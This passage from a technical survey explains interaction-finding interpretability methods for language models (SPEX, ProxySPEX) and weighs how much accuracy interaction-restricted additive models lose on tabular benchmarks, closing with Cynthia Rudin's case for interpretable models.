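with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set of words $T$. This is a Fourier transform for on/off features. In the earlier example $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with actual values of 1 and a baseline of zero, the constant is $\tfrac12$, each single feature has the coefficient $-\tfrac14$, and the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ have $\tfrac14$. The other nine coefficients are zero. SPEX relies on the same being true of language models: only a few coefficients are large, and those involve few words.

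SPEX searches for the large coefficients as follows:

1. Give each word a random label of eight bits. A set's label is the sum of its words' labels, with each bit added separately and $1 + 1 = 0$.
2. Run the model on 256 masks built from these labels. A short calculation then sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, one for each possible label, and gives the total in each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
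3. Repeat with certain words switched in every mask, from present to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of signs identifies the set.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the bins and look for more.

Switching one word at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 words. SPEX needs 55 because it chooses the switches with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication. The code also tolerates some noise from the small coefficients. SPEX uses three independent sets of labels to separate most of the word sets that share a bin. Including the unswitched masks, a 1,000-word text takes $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ model calls, and a 100-word text takes 31,488. Below about 15 features, running every possible mask takes fewer calls.

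Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on new random masks as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the fitted function explains. They compared SPEX with LIME, which gives each word a separate effect, and with second-order Faith-Banzhaf, which fits every pair and is too slow for long texts. DROP and HotpotQA are question-answering datasets:

| Text | SPEX | LIME | All pairs |
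|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

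SPEX did better than LIME everywhere, but the gap was usually smaller for longer texts. Fitting all pairs, where possible, sometimes worked about as well as SPEX. On the longer DROP texts, SPEX left about half the variation unexplained, so its list of interactions is far from a complete account of the model on those texts.

The random masks also remove about half the words. In a text of 400 words, nearly all masks leave between 170 and 230 words, so $R^2$ measures how well SPEX predicts the model's behaviour on text that is far from the original. Kang and colleagues therefore also removed the most important features from the complete text. On long texts, removing the features SPEX selected changed the output more than removing those selected by methods that ignore interactions.

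HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three labelled sentences. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the labels are only a flat list. They can confirm that SPEX found relevant text, but not that it found the right interactions. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

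SPEX doesn't need access to a model's weights, so Kang and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, and the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model repeating its answer to the familiar puzzle, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

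### ProxySPEX: using trees to save model calls

Tens of thousands of calls to explain one answer is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that strong interactions usually have strong parts, much like the heredity rule in Sparse Interaction Additive Networks. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 examples from each of two tasks. When they removed one word from a set with a large coefficient, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

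Some of this pattern comes from the Fourier transform itself. If an output requires five particular words together, all 32 subsets of those words have coefficients of the same size, even though no word affects the output alone. The pattern is useful for finding interactions, but it is not evidence that the smaller sets have effects of their own.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. Trees suit this structure because they split on one word first and then add others. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, starting at the leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients without the splitting word, and half their difference gives those with it. A tree that outputs 1 only if words 1 and 2 are both present yields $\tfrac14$, $-\tfrac14$, $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$,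 as in the example above. About 200 coefficients retain nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

The number of masks is $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$ for $n$ features, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8 in the experiments. For 100 features this is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, and is roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model with one effect per feature. Total time falls only by a factor of about three for a small review classifier and five for an image-captioning task, because fitting the trees also takes time.

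The method works poorly when the smaller parts of an interaction have little effect on their own. In an artificial test, the output depended on ten random groups of five features, and each group's effect changed sign whenever one of its features changed. The trees had little to guide their early splits and performed badly. Such patterns are probably uncommon in ordinary text, but users can't assume that a given model has none. They can at least detect when the trees have failed by checking the fit on new masks.

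Butler and colleagues also used the method on a model's internal parts, treating 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B as features. They switched off random subsets of the heads 5,000 times and measured accuracy on history questions. Llama was more accurate when they used these results to choose which heads to remove than when they used a linear model. The test had only 111 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in the later layers.

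### Evidence about a deployed model

SPEX and ProxySPEX measure the deployed model itself, while a sparse transformer's circuit describes a different model trained to be readable. This is the main advantage of the post-hoc methods, but it depends on access to the deployed model's output probabilities. If the service running the model returns only text, an analyst has to estimate each probability by repeated sampling, which takes many more calls.

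An interaction search gives results for one text at a time. For the bracket task, it would find one pair in a text with two open brackets, and three pairs and a triple in a text with three. An analyst would have to compare many of these lists to guess that the model is counting. The circuit shows the rule directly and led to correct predictions about untested texts.

A negative interaction value may also be ambiguous, because it can mean either that two features are redundant or that one switches the other off, as in Oh's AND example. Kang and colleagues plausibly interpret negative interactions between parts of the dog in a photograph of a dog with a basketball as redundancy. In a circuit, one can follow the connections to see which of the two is happening.

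Neither method can prove that a deployed model will never use a particular combination of words. SPEX may miss weak or very large interactions, and a circuit covers only the task it was isolated for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness, which replace each unused unit with values from other texts instead of its average.

The methods could still be useful together. If a circuit in a bridged sparse model suggests that two words interact, an analyst can calculate that pair's four-point difference in the deployed model with only four calls, far fewer than a search needs. Finding no interaction in several texts would be a reason to doubt that the two models work the same way.

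## What the restriction costs in accuracy across many datasets

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from papers that introduced a method and tested it on a few datasets. That is too few to settle how much restricting interactions reduces accuracy, because the effect varies so much between datasets. In Koike's comparison, allowing pairwise interactions in an EBM halved its error on Bike Sharing. The same change raised the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.929 on the Adult income data, and from 0.829 to 0.831 on diabetes data.

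*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets. Five of the latter were unrestricted: random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. After 68,500 training runs, the paper concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This refutes the idea that only unrestricted models can be accurate, but a restricted model could still do much worse on a particular dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the result as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. It also criticises most comparisons for averaging over a whole collection of datasets instead of examining how performance varies with the data.

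### Pairs on 300 datasets

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tests CoGA2M, a model limited to interactions between pairs of features, on all 300 tabular datasets in the TALENT benchmark, which has published results for about 30 other models. CoGA2M builds each single-feature function from splines, which are curves made of short pieces joined at points called knots. Each feature gets splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots, so the model can fit both broad trends and fine detail. The function for a pair is a weighted sum of products of the two features' splines. Gradient descent fits all parts of the model together.

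To rank the models, Dimitriadis and colleagues used the Plackett-Luce method. It gives each model a positive strength $w$ and treats the results on a dataset as a race. The probability that $m$ models finish in the order 1, 2, …, $m$ is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{w_k}{w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots + w_m}.$$

If three models have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, for example, the first wins with probability 0.5. The second then beats the third with probability 0.6, so the order first, second, third has probability 0.3. The method finds the strengths that make the orders on all the datasets most probable, then sorts the models by strength.

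CoGA2M came 7th of 32 on both the 120 yes/no datasets and the 80 datasets with more than two classes, and 11th of 29 on the 100 regression datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe all three ranks as in the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it. They ran CoGA2M with fixed settings against competitors that had already been tuned for the benchmark, so tuning it might improve its rank.

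The ranks are good evidence that a model limited to two features per function can be competitively accurate. They are weaker evidence that the model is readable, because it has a heatmap for every pair of features.

Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so losing by 0.001 counts the same as losing by 0.2. For 22 of the regression datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues list $R^2$ for both CoGA2M and LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees without interaction limits. On the ordinary test data, CoGA2M did better on 15 of the 22, but its average lead was only 0.009.

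One dataset accounts for much of that contrast. On kin8nm, simulated data from a robot arm with eight links, CoGA2M explained 61.1% of the variance and LightGBM 82.4%, so the restricted model left more than twice as much unexplained. This loss cancels over 40% of CoGA2M's combined gains on the other 15 datasets. The likely cause is that CoGA2M only allows interactions between pairs of features, while the position of such an arm depends on sines and cosines of sums of several joint angles. The way CoGA2M builds pair functions from products may also contribute.

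The choice of datasets also affects the ranking. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Only 39 datasets in one collection of 300, apparently TALENT's, met their criteria. Some of the others were duplicates, came from images or had quality problems, but some failed only because they were too small or had an unsuitable licence.

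### Regions missing from the training data

A model may also have to predict for combinations of features that its training data did not cover. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by cutting a connected region out of the interior of a dataset. The points inside it became the test data, and the points outside served for training and validation. They used only regression datasets with numeric features, and searched for difficult regions as follows:

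1. An evolutionary algorithm proposes regions.
2. A simple model trains on the points outside a region and predicts those inside. This was k-nearest neighbours, which averages the most similar training points, for 28 datasets, and support vector regression for the other 12.
3. The algorithm moves towards regions where the predictions are worse, and saves the region each time $R^2$ drops.

For each dataset, they held out the saved regions with the lowest $R^2$ and trained CoGA2M and LightGBM on the remaining data. They then compared how far each model's $R^2$ on those regions fell below its $R^2$ on the ordinary test data.

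On average, CoGA2M's $R^2$ fell by 0.247 less than the other model's. Resampling the datasets 10,000 times (a bootstrap) gave a p-value of 0.006, and a t-test gave 0.023. These figures come from 22 of the 40 datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues excluded the rest because both models did worse than predicting the mean in the missing region, both did very well there, or neither had learned the ordinary data properly.

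The largest difference, 2.117, comes from a dataset of laptop prices. The paper's own rule should have excluded this dataset, because both models had a negative $R^2$ in the missing region. Without it, the average advantage falls to 0.158 and the p-value of the t-test rises to about 0.03. However, the advantage is fairly consistent within the selected group, where CoGA2M lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets.

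The exclusions matter more, because the rule removed two datasets about computer activity on which both models failed but CoGA2M failed much worse. Its $R^2$ in the missing regions was −111 and −232, compared with −5.7 and −5.5 for LightGBM, a difference that would matter to anyone relying on the predictions. Over all 40 datasets, CoGA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 24, which could easily be chance. The evidence therefore supports an advantage for CoGA2M where at least one model still predicts reasonably well, but not a general protection against unfamiliar data.

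Dimitriadis and colleagues explain the advantage by how well the data cover each function's inputs. Suppose a dataset has ten independent features, spread evenly over their ranges, and the missing region is the middle half of every range. A model that combines all ten features has no data there. But for any one pair, only one in 256 of the points in the middle of its heatmap is missing, because the other eight features must also fall in the middle half of their ranges. A model of pairs can learn nearly everything it needs from the remaining points.

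This works only if the true function has no important interactions above pairs, just as an additive decoder can draw unseen combinations of objects only if the full image is the sum of the objects' images. It also fails if two features are so correlated that their heatmap has a region with no data, where the splines can take almost any value. Dimitriadis and colleagues found steep slopes in such regions of some heatmaps, including one for football players' height and contract release clause. Boosted trees are less prone to extreme predictions because they build their predictions from averages of the training data.

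### A review of 430 datasets

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on real data, covering 430 datasets. Those papers reported that the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model was better on 19%, and the two were equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest.

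Because such verdicts depend on who makes them, Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported scores. They divided the additive model's loss by the network's and took the logarithm, using $1 - \text{AUC}$ as the loss for AUC. A positive value means the network did better. For example, if the additive model has an AUC of 0.80 and the network 0.85, the result is $\log(0.20/0.15) \approx 0.29$. After accounting for similarity between results from the same paper, they found no significant overall difference in RMSE, $R^2$ or AUC.

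In older studies, the better model depended on the size of the dataset. Additive models had better AUCs on datasets with up to 350 rows in studies before 2017, and networks had a slight lead on datasets with at least 2,800 rows until about 2015. Neither difference is significant in later studies. After accounting for the recorded characteristics of the data and networks, 76% to 97% of the remaining variation was between papers rather than between datasets within a paper. How each team prepared its data and tuned its models may therefore matter a great deal, but most papers reported too little about this to check.

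The review has little evidence about large networks. Of the networks whose depth the papers reported, 70% had a single hidden layer. Where size was reported, in about a third of cases, the median was 21 parameters, excluding the input layer. By comparison, the neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues has about 6,400 parameters per feature. The median dataset had seven features and 1,400 rows. For problems of that size, an additive model is a reasonable first choice, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of model are equally accurate.

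### Bias and variance

Whether a restriction helps or hurts depends on two sources of error. Suppose the target is $y = f(x) + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and a method learns $\hat f$ from a random training set. Its expected squared error at $x$ is

$$\sigma^2 + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\bigl[\hat f(x)\bigr].$$

The squared difference in the middle is the bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training sets. The variance on the right measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Forbidding an interaction that exists adds bias, while allowing it adds variance because the model has more to estimate.

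When features are independent, forbidding an interaction adds a bias equal to the variance of its purified term, and more data does not reduce it. In the earlier example $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, this bias is $1/9$ for each product.

The cost of allowing an interaction falls as the data grow. For a least-squares fit, estimating $m$ extra numbers from $n$ rows adds about $\sigma^2 m/n$ to the average squared error. If the model divides each feature into ten ranges, a purified interaction of order $k$ has $9^k$ free numbers, or 81 for a pair. Including the pair $\{1,2\}$ is worthwhile if

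$$\frac{81\,\sigma^2}{n} < \frac19,$$

which means more than 729 rows when the noise variance is 1. An equally strong interaction among three features needs 6,561 rows, and one among four needs 59,049. Doubling the noise variance doubles all these numbers. Methods that fit smooth functions need fewer rows, but higher orders still cost more.

A restriction should therefore improve accuracy when the dataset is small or noisy and the true interactions are of low order. It should reduce accuracy when the dataset is large, has little noise and contains strong interactions above the allowed order, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias from the restriction. The older AUC results in the review by Doohan and colleagues fit this pattern, and the results on kin8nm show how large the bias can be.

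However, penalizing large weights and averaging over many models also reduce variance, and they do so without ruling out any interaction. Erickson and colleagues found that models pretrained on other tables dominated on small datasets, where one might expect a restricted model to have the advantage. Pretraining supplies information about what tables usually look like, so these models need less new data.

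### Explainable boosting machines and pretrained models

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one of these pretrained models, released in September and trained on artificial tables. To make predictions for a new dataset, the model takes the training rows as part of its input, so its weights don't need retraining. It can handle up to a million rows and 6,000 features, and it doesn't limit how many features can interact.

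The EBM is on TabArena's leaderboard, which still accepts new entries. According to Prior Labs, every method in the top ten is now either a pretrained model or an automated system that combines highly tuned models, so no EBM is among them. TabPFN-3.5's most accurate version, Thinking, ranks first of 89 and beats RealMLP, the best model that isn't pretrained, on 96% of the data splits. On TALENT, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 37 and beats CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, on 91% of the splits. CoGA2M's top-third ranking was therefore against an earlier set of models.

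These are the developer's own results, and a win rate, like a rank, doesn't show the size of a gap: a model that is always better by 0.001 wins every time. The results show that restricted models no longer compete for first place on tabular benchmarks, but not how much accuracy someone would lose by choosing an EBM. On BeyondArena, a benchmark with more varied data, tuned ordinary networks still did best, ahead of pretrained models, on large datasets and when the test rows came from a later period or from groups absent in training. With at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on the later-period and absent-group tests.

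### Rudin's argument

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, should use interpretable models instead of black boxes explained afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

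This objection is strongest against explanations that replace the model with a simpler function, as SPEX does for a language model. An exactly calculated four-point difference correctly describes the model's outputs at four points, but someone may mistake it for an account of the whole model.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. According to Doohan and colleagues' summary, she argues that no algorithm is consistently best on tabular data, that the differences in accuracy are often smaller than the effects of tuning, and that publication bias exaggerates these differences. She adds that if the data allow many models with about the same accuracy, one of them is likely to be simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, concludes that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets. It also stresses how hard it is to persuade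 people to use a model in practice, and describes interpretability as a key factor.

The bias-variance calculation suggests that this part of the argument is strongest for noisy data, where many different models fit about equally well and a simple one has a good chance of being among the best. With little noise and many rows, as in a precise simulation, there can be enough evidence to rule out every model that lacks the right interactions.

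Some problems do need high-order interactions, and a readable model that makes many more mistakes can harm the people it is meant to protect. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends comparing the performance of models of different complexity. It cites older work by Hand, who found that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining 10% matters depends on the decision. Part of an unrestricted model's lead on test data may also come from patterns that a doctor would want to remove, as in the pneumonia records, where a model gained accuracy by treating asthma as protective.

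Images and text are a harder case for Rudin's position. An additive model of medical images could show exactly how the brightness of each pixel affects the prediction, but a doctor would learn almost nothing from this, because the same pixel may show bone in one image and background in the next. Doohan and colleagues limit their conclusion to tabular data and acknowledge the strong results of neural networks elsewhere.

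Finally, many people have to examine models they did not train. Prior Labs offers the Thinking version of TabPFN-3.5 through its online service, so a customer can't retrain it with a limit on interactions. The customer could fit an additive model to its predictions, but this copy would be an explanation of the kind Rudin criticises, and someone would have to measure how often it disagrees with the original. Her argument can still influence whether a hospital or court buys such a model, but once the model is in use, an outside auditor has only post-hoc methods.
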